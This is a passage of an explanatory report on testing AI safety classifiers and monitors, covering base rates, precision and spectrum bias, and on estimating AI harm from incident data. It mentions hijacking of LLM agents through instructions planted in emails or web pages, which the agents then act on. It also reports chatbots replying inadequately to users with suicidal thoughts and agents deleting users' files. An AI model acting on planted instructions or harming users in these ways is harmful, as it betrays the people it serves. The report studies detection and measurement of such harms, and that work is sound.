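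At the end of each day, these simulated users reported every mistake the guardrail had made. Real users would notice far fewer, and their reports would probably also be lopsided. People know at once when a guardrail blocks a legitimate request, but may never learn that an agent has passed their medical details to a stranger. A guardrail that learned mostly from complaints about blocking could become more permissive, and reversing labels at random doesn't reproduce this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be systematically wrong. With a small change to their set-up, they could withhold every report of one kind of privacy leak during the simulated days and see whether the guardrail became worse at stopping it. They could measure this because they score the guardrail on separate cases whose true labels are all known.

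## How should a classifier built from incidents be tested?

The classifier in the earlier example flags 90% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones. If its developer tests it on 1,000 incidents and 1,000 harmless sessions, it will flag 900 incidents and 50 harmless sessions, so 94.7% of its flags will be right. Among the million sessions in the running example, it flags 900 harmful sessions and 49,950 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its flags are right. The share is lower because only one in a thousand sessions is harmful in real use, compared with half of those in the test.

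### Which measures depend on the base rate

The share of flags that are right is called precision. Let π be the base rate, TPR the sensitivity (or true-positive rate) and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that the classifier flags. Correct flags then make up π × TPR of all sessions, and wrong flags make up (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

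Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives a simpler form:

odds that a flag is right = [π / (1 − π)] × (TPR / FPR)

For this classifier TPR / FPR is 18, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 18. On the balanced test, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 18:1. In use, it raises them from 1:999 to only 18:999, or about 1:55. Prior correction would adjust the predicted probabilities to match these lower odds, but it wouldn't improve the flags, because it doesn't change the ranking of sessions.

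Sensitivity depends only on harmful sessions and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones, so neither changes when a tester adds more of one kind. The AUC doesn't change either. Precision, accuracy (the share of all sessions classified correctly) and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) depend on both kinds, so they can change.

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
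|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 0.92 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.26 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.004 | 95.0% | 99.99% |

A balanced test can also favour the wrong classifier. Suppose a rival flags 60% of harmful sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones. On the balanced test its F1 score is 0.75, against 0.92 for the first classifier. At a base rate of 0.1%, the rival's F1 score is 0.18 against 0.03, and its precision is 11% against 1.8%. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares tools that look for false citations, points out that the order by precision never changes, because it depends only on TPR / FPR. But precision itself can be very low. At a 2% base rate, about 24 of every 25 citations that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a reversal between two detectors of AI-generated images. At a 1%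 base rate, the system that combined several detectors would have a precision of 13%, against 57% for its rival, because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell from the innocent-looking early steps of a task that it will end in something unethical. On balanced data, Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 score (0.839) than GPT-5.4 (0.815). At a base rate of 8%, Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%, though GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical cases and Gemma only 14%. No model reached a precision of 70% while missing at most 25% of the unethical cases. The 8% is roughly the share of user requests to chatbots that are malicious, which the researchers admit is only a proxy for how often a model misbehaves. At a base rate of 0.1%, Gemma's error rates would give a precision of about 0.6%.

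A classifier with low precision can still be useful. A developer who considers a missed harm 500 times as bad as an unnecessary request for approval should accept up to 500 false alarms for each harm caught. At a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier raises about 55 false alarms for each harm caught, so it is well worth using, at least if users still read the requests after so many false alarms. At 0.01%, it raises about 555 and is no longer worth using.

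*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) suggests raising the effective base rate by checking only the riskiest decisions. If the classifier ran only on sessions with write access, with the same error rates, its precision would rise from 1.8% to 5.1%, but the classifier would miss all 400 harms in the other sessions.

### Blatant cases and easy controls

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate change if the test sessions are easier to classify than those in actual use. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias, and it arises when the cases in a test are unusually blatant or the controls unusually innocuous.

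Suppose the classifier flags 98% of harms with write access, which tend to be blatant, and 78% of the others. It then flags 90% of all 1,000 harms. But the incident dataset with uneven detection holds 300 harms with write access and 40 without, and the classifier flags 95.6% of those, so a test on that dataset would put its miss rate at about 4% instead of 10%.

The choice of controls can have the same effect. Suppose the classifier flags 13% of harmless sessions with write access and 3% of those without it, which comes to 5% of all harmless sessions. Its false-positive rate would be 3.5% on logs of casual chat, where 5% of sessions have write access, and 9% on professional programmers' logs, where 60% do.

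Medical researchers measure this kind of error with the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among ill people divided by the odds among healthy ones:

diagnostic odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

The classifier's true value is 171. A test that used the recorded incidents as cases and casual chats as controls would give about 606, about 3.5 times the true value, and no correction for the base rate would reveal the error.

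Research on real medical tests has found a similar factor. In 1999 Jeroen Lijmer and colleagues compared the designs of 184 studies covering 218 diagnostic tests. Diagnostic odds ratios were 3.0 times as high in studies that recruited ill people and controls separately as in studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). They were 2.2 times as high (1.5 to 3.3) in studies that confirmed positive and negative results by different methods. Incident data often has this second flaw too, because someone investigates the incidents but the builder only assumes the controls are harmless.

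In 2006 Anne Rutjes and colleagues repeated the analysis with 487 studies. Those that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high. But only five studies had this design, and the confidence interval of 0.6 to 37.3 includes the possibility of no inflation. The evidence was firmer for studies that collected their data retrospectively, as incident databases do. Their odds ratios were 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2). A larger analysis, of 705 studies, found no statistically significant average effect of case-control designs, and the effect varied substantially between medical questions.

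Clinical prediction rules, which combine symptoms and test results into a risk estimate, are probably the closest medical parallel to a safety classifier. *Evidence of design-related bias among studies validating clinical prediction rule* examined 287 validation studies and found that case-control designs inflated results by a factor of 2.2 (1.2 to 4.3). In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, by contrast, leaving out the four studies with separate control groups made no material difference. However, the remaining five gave a diagnostic odds ratio of 280 (69 to 1,130), an interval so wide that a threefold inflation could easily have gone unnoticed. A test that looks for a bacterium's DNA may also be less affected by easy controls than a classifier that reads text.

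If a threefold inflation of the odds ratio came entirely from the false-positive rate, a classifier with a real false-positive rate of 5% would appear to have one of 1.7%. A developer would then expect 5% precision in use but get 1.8%. Dividing every published odds ratio by three would not correct this, because the size of the inflation varies too much.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

An attacker can hijack an LLM agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that check the record of an agent's actions for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six reported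 no test on a second benchmark or source. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some work.

They then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, using 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others. One detector, a logistic regression based on which tools an agent called and features such as session length, had an AUC of 0.879. They set its threshold in advance so that it flagged 80% of the hijacked training sessions, and in the test it flagged 77% of hijacked sessions and 19% of the others. About 80% of its flags were correct in this roughly balanced test set. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12 false alarms for each attack it detected, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%.

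The choice of harmless sessions also affects precision. The 825 sessions included 225 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resembled attacks. The detector flagged 39% of these but only 12% of the ordinary harmless sessions. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A published precision therefore means little unless the evaluators also say which harmless sessions they used.

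Another detector, which only counted words and word pairs, reached an AUC of 0.999 with no false alarms. This is another case of a classifier learning the source, because the benchmark's creators had generated each category of session from its own template, and the wording differed between templates. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones.

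When Abbasi and colleagues tested the trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, none did better than chance. Their AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, and the word counter scored 0.52. The same word counter scored 0.996 when it was retrained on AgentDojo and tested on different tasks there, mostly because it recognised a few fixed attack phrases. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including the tools and the definition of a successful attack, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the failure. It does show that a high AUC on one benchmark shouldn't be treated as evidence about another.

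The AUC also depended on which sessions counted as harmless. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the harmless AgentDojo sessions raised the logistic regression's AUC from 0.47 to 0.63, with no change to the detector.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer across benchmarks. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it had been trained on neither benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, though this may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt there. At a 2% attack rate, its own decision rule would still have a precision of only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. A monitor can therefore rank attacks well across benchmarks and still produce unreliable flags when attacks are rare.

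### Strict thresholds

A classifier with 90% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 0.1%. The AUC averages performance over all thresholds, most of which allow far more false positives than this, and accuracy is usually reported only at the default threshold.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that a classifier's average accuracy can improve while it catches fewer unsafe texts at strict thresholds. They fine-tuned a Llama model to classify text as safe or unsafe, and tested it with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning raised the average accuracy over the test datasets. With reasoning, the classifier caught 77% of unsafe texts at the default threshold but also flagged 15% of safe ones. At a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, it caught 13.8% of unsafe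 texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

This seems to happen because reasoning pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. In one example, a model put the chance that a harmless prompt was unsafe at 9% before reasoning and 99% afterwards. A stricter threshold can't remove a mistake that scores as high as the correct flags. Combining the scores with and without reasoning recovered much of what each did well. Even so, a classifier that catches 40% of harms with a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of only 3.9% when the base rate of harm is 0.1%.

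### The precision of an incident dataset

If software selected the records in a dataset, the formula for precision also gives the share of them that describe real incidents. The dataset contains everything the software flagged, including its false alarms.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this with financial data, where official calendars show which records are real. Their program scanned share-index futures for sudden price moves, which it recorded as reactions to economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of dates:

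| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Records | False records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 126 | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 122 | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 596 | 81.7% |

Averaging the precision on the first two sets gives an estimate of 95.5% for the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, so that estimate was 422% too high. The formula predicted 17.7%, a relative error of 3.3%. It came this close partly because it used the third set's own base rate and sensitivity, which a dataset builder often won't know. If Huang and colleagues had instead used the 90% sensitivity from the Federal Reserve dates, the formula would have given about 23%, still much closer to the actual figure than the average was.

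The program had a scaling error that made it accept 36% of ordinary price windows. Testing it on Federal Reserve dates could not expose the error, because every date had a real announcement and so none could be wrongly accepted. For the same reason, validating an incident filter on the AI Incident Database would reveal almost nothing about how often the filter accepts irrelevant news.

This problem arises in RiskNet because its sources differ so much. Zhang and colleagues apply the same language-model screen to existing incident databases, a licensed feed of negative AI stories, and general news that has passed a keyword filter. Suppose such a screen accepts 97% of relevant reports and 2% of irrelevant ones. If 80% of the reports from an incident database are relevant, 99.5% of those it accepts will be relevant. If only 5% of the filtered general news is relevant, the figure falls to 72%.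 A single precision figure for the combined dataset would be too low for the incident database and too high for the general news.

Precision can also differ between categories of incident. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares a community's list of security risks with a large collection of incidents that a classifier had sorted into categories. In hand checks, the classifier's precision was 93% in its best categories and 13% in its worst. Part of the gap could be due to rarity, since the same error rates give lower precision for rarer categories. All 323 checks came from the security part of the collection, so for the part about other AI harms, the analysis had to start by assuming that any precision from 0 to 100% was equally likely.

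False records don't necessarily make a real association look weaker. They passed the same filter as the true records, so they share whatever features the filter selects for. In the financial data, the false records made the market's reaction look larger by one statistic and smaller by another. A developer who trains a classifier on a contaminated incident dataset therefore can't assume its estimates are conservative.

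### How many harmless sessions a test needs

At low base rates, a small absolute error in the false-positive rate changes precision much more than a small error in sensitivity does. In the running example, if the classifier's sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, its precision would be 1.6% instead of 1.8%. If its false-positive rate were 10% instead of 5%, its precision would be 0.9%.

Establishing a very low false-positive rate takes many harmless sessions. As with harms in an audit, finding no false alarms in n harmless sessions puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the rule, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The word counter that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms in 825 sessions,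 which is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4%. Even if the test sessions were fully representative, its precision would be at least 77% at a 2% attack rate but could be as low as about 14% at a 0.1% attack rate.

To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.09%, a developer needs about 3,330 harmless sessions without a single false alarm. That is a minimum, and a good classifier would often fail such a test by bad luck. Suppose the true rate is 0.03%, three times better than required:

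| Harmless sessions tested | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3,330 | 0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 65% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 96% |

These sessions should come from ordinary traffic. Twenty thousand random sessions would contain about 20 harmful ones. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.03% would flag about 18 of those, plus six harmless ones. Reviewers need to read only those 24 flagged sessions to estimate the false-positive rate, since nearly all the unflagged sessions are harmless. Estimating sensitivity takes far more work, because someone has to look for the harmful sessions that the classifier missed.

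The calculation assumes that sessions are independent. If one customer runs the same harmless task 5,000 times, the classifier will probably flag all of those sessions or none. The developer should therefore sample across many customers and compute the interval by customer, for example by repeatedly resampling customers at random, keeping each customer's sessions together, and recalculating the rate.

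### A test procedure

The developer should set aside the test data before training anything. The test data should include every record from certain sources and from the most recent months, not a random tenth of the records. All the reports of one incident, and all the paraphrases of one prompt, have to stay on the same side of the split, or the classifier can score well by memorizing them.

A test should hold out whatever is likely to change when the classifier is used. On AgentDrift, holding out tasks made no detectable difference to the detectors' AUCs. But hiding tool names, to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools, lowered a neural network's AUC from 0.94 to 0.67 and raised its false-positive rate from 4.5% to 74%. A test that held out only tasks would have missed this. Some kinds of harm should be held out too. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor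 on various collections of known misbehaviour, drawing on 153,581 examples, and found that it improved mostly on misbehaviour similar to what it was trained on.

Next, the developer sets the threshold using random harmless traffic that is not part of the test, then keeps it fixed. Adjusting it on the test data would make the result look better than it is. The fixed threshold needs its own test because it can miss its target. Abbasi and colleagues set the threshold for the neural network from AgentDrift to catch 80% of attacks, but the network caught 68%.

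The developer then uses the held-out incidents to estimate sensitivity for each kind of harm, and random traffic from the most recent months to estimate the false-positive rate. Recorded incidents will still tend to be blatant, so the developer should add harms found by reviewing random unflagged sessions. Hard negatives help find weaknesses, but their false-positive rate should be reported separately because, as Ho and colleagues warn, a rate measured on deliberately difficult cases may not describe typical traffic.

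The published results should include the sensitivity and false-positive rate, with their intervals, and the precision at several base rates. For the running example, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would be sensible, since the developer may not know the true rate to within a factor of ten. Readers with a different base rate can calculate their precision from the sensitivity and false-positive rate, but not from an F1 score alone.

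The developer has to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrails that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the guardrail. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose to 15%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so a developer who monitored only the AUC would have missed the increase. In the nine comparisons from the first half of the study, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% without any new labels.

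## Can incident data show how often AI systems cause harm?

The number of incidents in a dataset is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × detection probability

The running example has 1,000,000 sessions, a 0.1% risk of harm per session and an average detection probability of 34%, which together give 340 recorded cases. Ten million sessions with a tenth of the risk and the same detection probability would also give 340, as would a million sessions with about a third of the risk and perfect detection. None of the three quantities can therefore be determined from the count alone. A developer who also knows the number of sessions can divide 340 by a million to get 0.034%, but that is the risk multiplied by the detection probability, so it only sets a lower limit on the risk.

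### When a trend can be trusted

Finding out whether the agent is becoming safer takes less information than finding out how safe it is. Dividing this year's recorded incidents per session by last year's gives

observed ratio = true ratio × (this year's detection probability / last year's)

If the detection probability stays the same, it cancels out, however low it is. Suppose that use of the agent triples to 3 million sessions and the recorded incidents double to 680. Recorded incidents per session have then fallen by a third, but the true change depends on detection:

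| Detection probability this year | Harms this year | Risk per session | Change from last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% (unchanged) | 2,000 | 0.067% | down by a third |
| 68% | 1,000 | 0.033% | down by two thirds |
| 17% | 4,000 | 0.133% | up by a third |

Detection might double because a lawsuit has drawn reporters to the subject, or halve because deleted databases are no longer news.

The average detection probability can also change when the probability of noticing each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose again that the agent becomes popular with programmers and the share of sessions with write access rises from 20% to 50%. A million sessions then cause 1,750 harms instead of 1,000. If the dataset still captures half of the harms with write access and a tenth of the others, it will hold 775 cases instead of 340. Recorded incidents rise 2.3-fold while harm rises 1.75-fold, because a larger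 share of the harm now comes from sessions with write access, where people are more likely to notice it. The developer can avoid this distortion by calculating a separate trend for each kind of session.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues separated use from harm in their estimate of how often chatbots respond badly to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a reply as inadequate if it encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

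The estimate started with the number of people using chatbots. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, about 18% of them in the United States, and received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI sites. Multiplying 140 million by 0.18 and dividing by 0.75 gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots. The same method gave 243 million for December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to each week's user count gave the number of such conversations.

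Based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, they assumed that about 60% of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with inadequate replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

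According to these figures, chatbots handled each conversation better in 2025, but total harm rose because use grew faster than the replies improved. Someone who saw only the totals might think the chatbots were getting worse.

The annual totals also don't show changes within a year. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, these inputs imply about 120,000 inadequate conversations a month in the last quarter, compared with an average of 200,000 a month in 2024. Total harm would then have been falling by the end of 2025, even though the total for the year was higher than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

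The 0.60 for 2024 assumes that OpenAI's 60% applies to the whole year and to every company. Extending OpenAI's figures to other companies is the most doubtful step in the estimate, and it matters more in 2025 because ChatGPT's share of users was shrinking. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini. If other companies handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still gave inadequate replies in 60% of them, harm per conversation would be 0.42 instead of 0.33, and the total would be about 5 million. The trend would be in the same direction, but the improvement would be much smaller. Companion apps such as Character.AI may differ more, since they were designed to be agreeable and many of their users are teenagers.

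The failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI described as "challenging", so they probably overstate how often chatbots fail in ordinary ones. If they overstate it by the same factor in both years, the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are too high, but the trend is unaffected. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the 0.15% that OpenAI published in October 2025 to both years. An error in that figure would change the totals, and if people confided in chatbots less readily in 2024, it would distort the trend too. The researchers also had no test results for models older than GPT-4o, assumed that everyone used the default model, and may have counted a conversation that ran for several weeks more than once.

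To allow for all this, they assumed that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two in either direction and the conversation estimates by a factor of 1.5. Their program gave a 58.6% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, a 9.8% probability that both grew, and a 31.6% probability that the trend could not be classified.

Matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor, while the number of conversations tripled. If the estimates in the table are right, harm per conversation nearly halved, but a reader who assumed that the databases caught a constant share of harm would conclude that it had doubled or tripled. The estimates also imply that entries per harmful conversation rose about 3.6-fold in the AI Incident Database and almost sixfold in the OECD's monitor. Without duplicates and general articles, the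 OECD's entries shrink to one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases agree with their estimates in direction, which is true of total harm but not of harm per conversation.

### Deepfakes without a denominator

Abraham and colleagues trust statistical models of incident counts much less. They built one that adjusts for reporting delays, amount of use and media attention, and concluded that no such model can determine risk by itself. They prefer to have expert panels read the incidents and declare what phase a harm has reached, as health agencies do during an epidemic. One reason is the weak match they found between the AI Incident Database and California's collision reports. They also tried the model on deepfakes, which have no official count.

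They had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 but no figure for how many deepfakes people made. As a substitute they used stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. They added up the stars of eight open-source projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. In outline, the model was

ln(expected incidents) = ln(weighted stars) + a + b × (Google searches for "deepfake")

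One analysis treated incidents beyond the expected number as a sign of excess risk. An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes found an increase in March 2022, although the raw count did not surge until 2023. The excess persisted for the remaining 43 months.

Stars are a weak measure of use. People can star a project without ever making a deepfake, and customers of a commercial face-swapping app leave no stars. In the model, doubling the stars doubles the expected incidents. If real use grew tenfold while stars grew fivefold, the apparent risk would double even though each deepfake was no more likely to cause harm. The adjustment for Google searches could cause the opposite error, because serious incidents make people search for the word "deepfake".

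Abraham and colleagues reran the analysis with other half-lives and settings, and the increase remained. But every version used stars, so the reruns couldn't test whether stars were the problem. They link the change in March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, yet both appeared on GitHub in 2023. They acknowledge that without a real measure of use, the result describes reporting relative to tool availability, not risk per use.

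The final classification depended on judgement too. Under their own rules, the latest period was "endemic mitigated", meaning that harm persists but safeguards contain it. They changed this to "endemic unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention had lastingly reduced the risk. This was sensible, but another panel could have kept the first label. The evidence seems to better support the conclusion of Mengesha and colleagues, who looked at deepfake scams and declared the trend unclassifiable because attackers don't disclose how many people they target and failed attempts go unreported.

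Experts notice things that a model leaves out, such as a company's launch in a new city. But they still need some idea of how much a system is used, and readers may mistake their opinion for a measurement. Abraham and colleagues recount that a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as a default business model. Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, according to a "study". Mengesha and colleagues also rely on judgement, but they express each judgement as a number that a critic can replace.

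### An index for insurers

Insurers need to know the rate of harm to set prices. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. They could not find the data to calculate a true rate, so they compared the growth in incidents with the growth in AI use since 2023.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's moderation figures, and Anthropic's moderation figures, such as the number of banned accounts. The usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the tokens (pieces of text) that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts twice. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19 times, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen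 by 80%.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the result leaving out each series in turn, and then each possible pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. In the exception, only the companies' own disclosures remained on the incident side, and missing data for 2023 made the ratio rise sharply. These checks help guard against an error in a single series, but they can't detect a bias that most of the series share, such as one caused by falling detection of incidents.

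Trout and colleagues think growing public interest in AI probably brings more incidents into the AI Incident Database, while journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger. If so, detection (the share of incidents that reach the database) has fallen, and the index exaggerates the improvement. Detection would have to fall to a fifth of its 2023 level to explain the entire decline in the index. That would be a large drop in two years, but nobody has measured detection.

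The companies' figures have a different problem, because a company that spends more on moderation finds more violations. They also include harm that the company prevented, such as by closing a scammer's account in time. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index and makes their conclusion cautious. But the index measures growth since 2023, so constant inflation would cancel out. The conclusion would be cautious only if the inflation had grown. A single policy change can also dominate the figures. After one such change, OpenAI removed links to shared chats en masse in 2024. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals, which would otherwise have made up more than 80% of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

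The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller difference. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%.

The measures of use are also questionable. Companies' spending on access to models grew 25-fold, but most of the recorded incidents involve consumers. Newer models process many more tokens to answer the same question, which lowers the number of incidents per token without making any answer safer. Trout and colleagues' estimate of the growth in use ranges from 15-fold to 34-fold, depending on which series they leave out. They conclude only that use is growing much faster than incidents, and say the index doesn't measure the absolute level of risk.

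### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars have a better measure of use, miles driven, because a mile is roughly comparable for a robotaxi and a human driver. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database was roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024. The number per million miles seemed to fall, but with so few incidents the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator provide many more cases.

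*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used these reports to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. As in Jang's comparison, companies had to report even minor bumps. Human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, $1,000 in most states, and they often don't report even those crashes. By one estimate, more than half of all US crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

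The researchers removed duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, that weren't really crashes, or in which a human was driving, and two with no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. Counting every "maybe" as a yes, they found 159 such crashes, or 22%.

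Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). If Teoh and colleagues had skipped the last step, they would have counted 372 Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, and the cars would have looked almost twice as dangerous as human drivers.

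The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, so the researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes they dismissed, or 45%. The reports mention police involvement in 16% of the dismissed crashes. Counting those as reportable would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3, still well below the human rate. Even that may be too high, because police may be more willing to attend a minor collision when one of the cars has no driver.

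Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. It uses the same federal reports and lists the ones it counted, so outsiders can check the figures.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
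| Waymo, any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The relative difference is almost the same in the two analyses of injury crashes, although both absolute rates are about two and a half times as high in Waymo's analysis. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises that rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo notes that the 32% is a national figure and may be wrong for particular cities.

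Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, which explains part of the difference in injuries. The results also don't extend to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. Jang's comparison of crash types includes those companies but can't provide a rate.

In June 2025 the regulator raised its reporting threshold to roughly the level at which people report crashes to the police. This should spare researchers much of the reading that Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable as the fleets grow. But the raw reports may show a drop in crashes after that date even if the cars haven't changed.

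AI agents have no obvious unit of use comparable to miles driven for cars. One session may last for two messages and another for two days, so if sessions grow longer, harm per session can rise while harm per command stays the same. For data loss, the number of write commands would probably be a better measure of use than the number of sessions.

### Where a base rate can come from

Prior correction needs a base rate with the same unit, definition of harm and period as the uses the model will score. In the chatbot estimates, the average for 2025 was 0.33 inadequate replies per relevant conversation, but the figure for October to December was 0.08. A developer who used the 2025 average to correct a model for use in January 2026 would have started with a base rate about four times too high.

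A random sample of the developer's own traffic comes closest to meeting these conditions, but it has to be large. In 10,000 sessions from the running example, reviewers would find about ten harms, and the 95% interval for the base rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. After prior correction, the risk with write access could be anywhere from 0.14% to 0.55%. That range includes the 0.2% threshold for requiring human approval, so the developer still wouldn't know whether to require it. With 100,000 sessions, the range would narrow to between 0.24% and 0.36%, which is entirely above the threshold.

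Even a large sample misses harm that leaves no trace in the session, such as when a user discovers weeks later that the agent deleted the wrong files. It also leaves out customers whose contracts forbid the developer from reading their data. If those customers use the agent for riskier work, the estimated base rate will be too low.

Outsiders often have to use the prevalence figures that developers publish, and it is easy to mistake the unit. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of weekly users. If each user had 20 conversations a week, and the users concerned each had one conversation of this kind, the share of conversations would be 0.0075%. The figure also measures how often people raise the subject, not how often the chatbot responds badly.

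If a developer measured prevalence with a classifier, the classifier's mistakes are part of the result. The earlier classifier, with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, flags 5.085% of sessions when only 0.1% are harmful. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here it gives 0.00085 / 0.85, or 0.1%. If the developer believed the false-positive rate was 4.9%, the result would be 0.22%, and at 5.1% it would be negative. According to Mengesha and colleagues, OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change its figures for such rare conversations.

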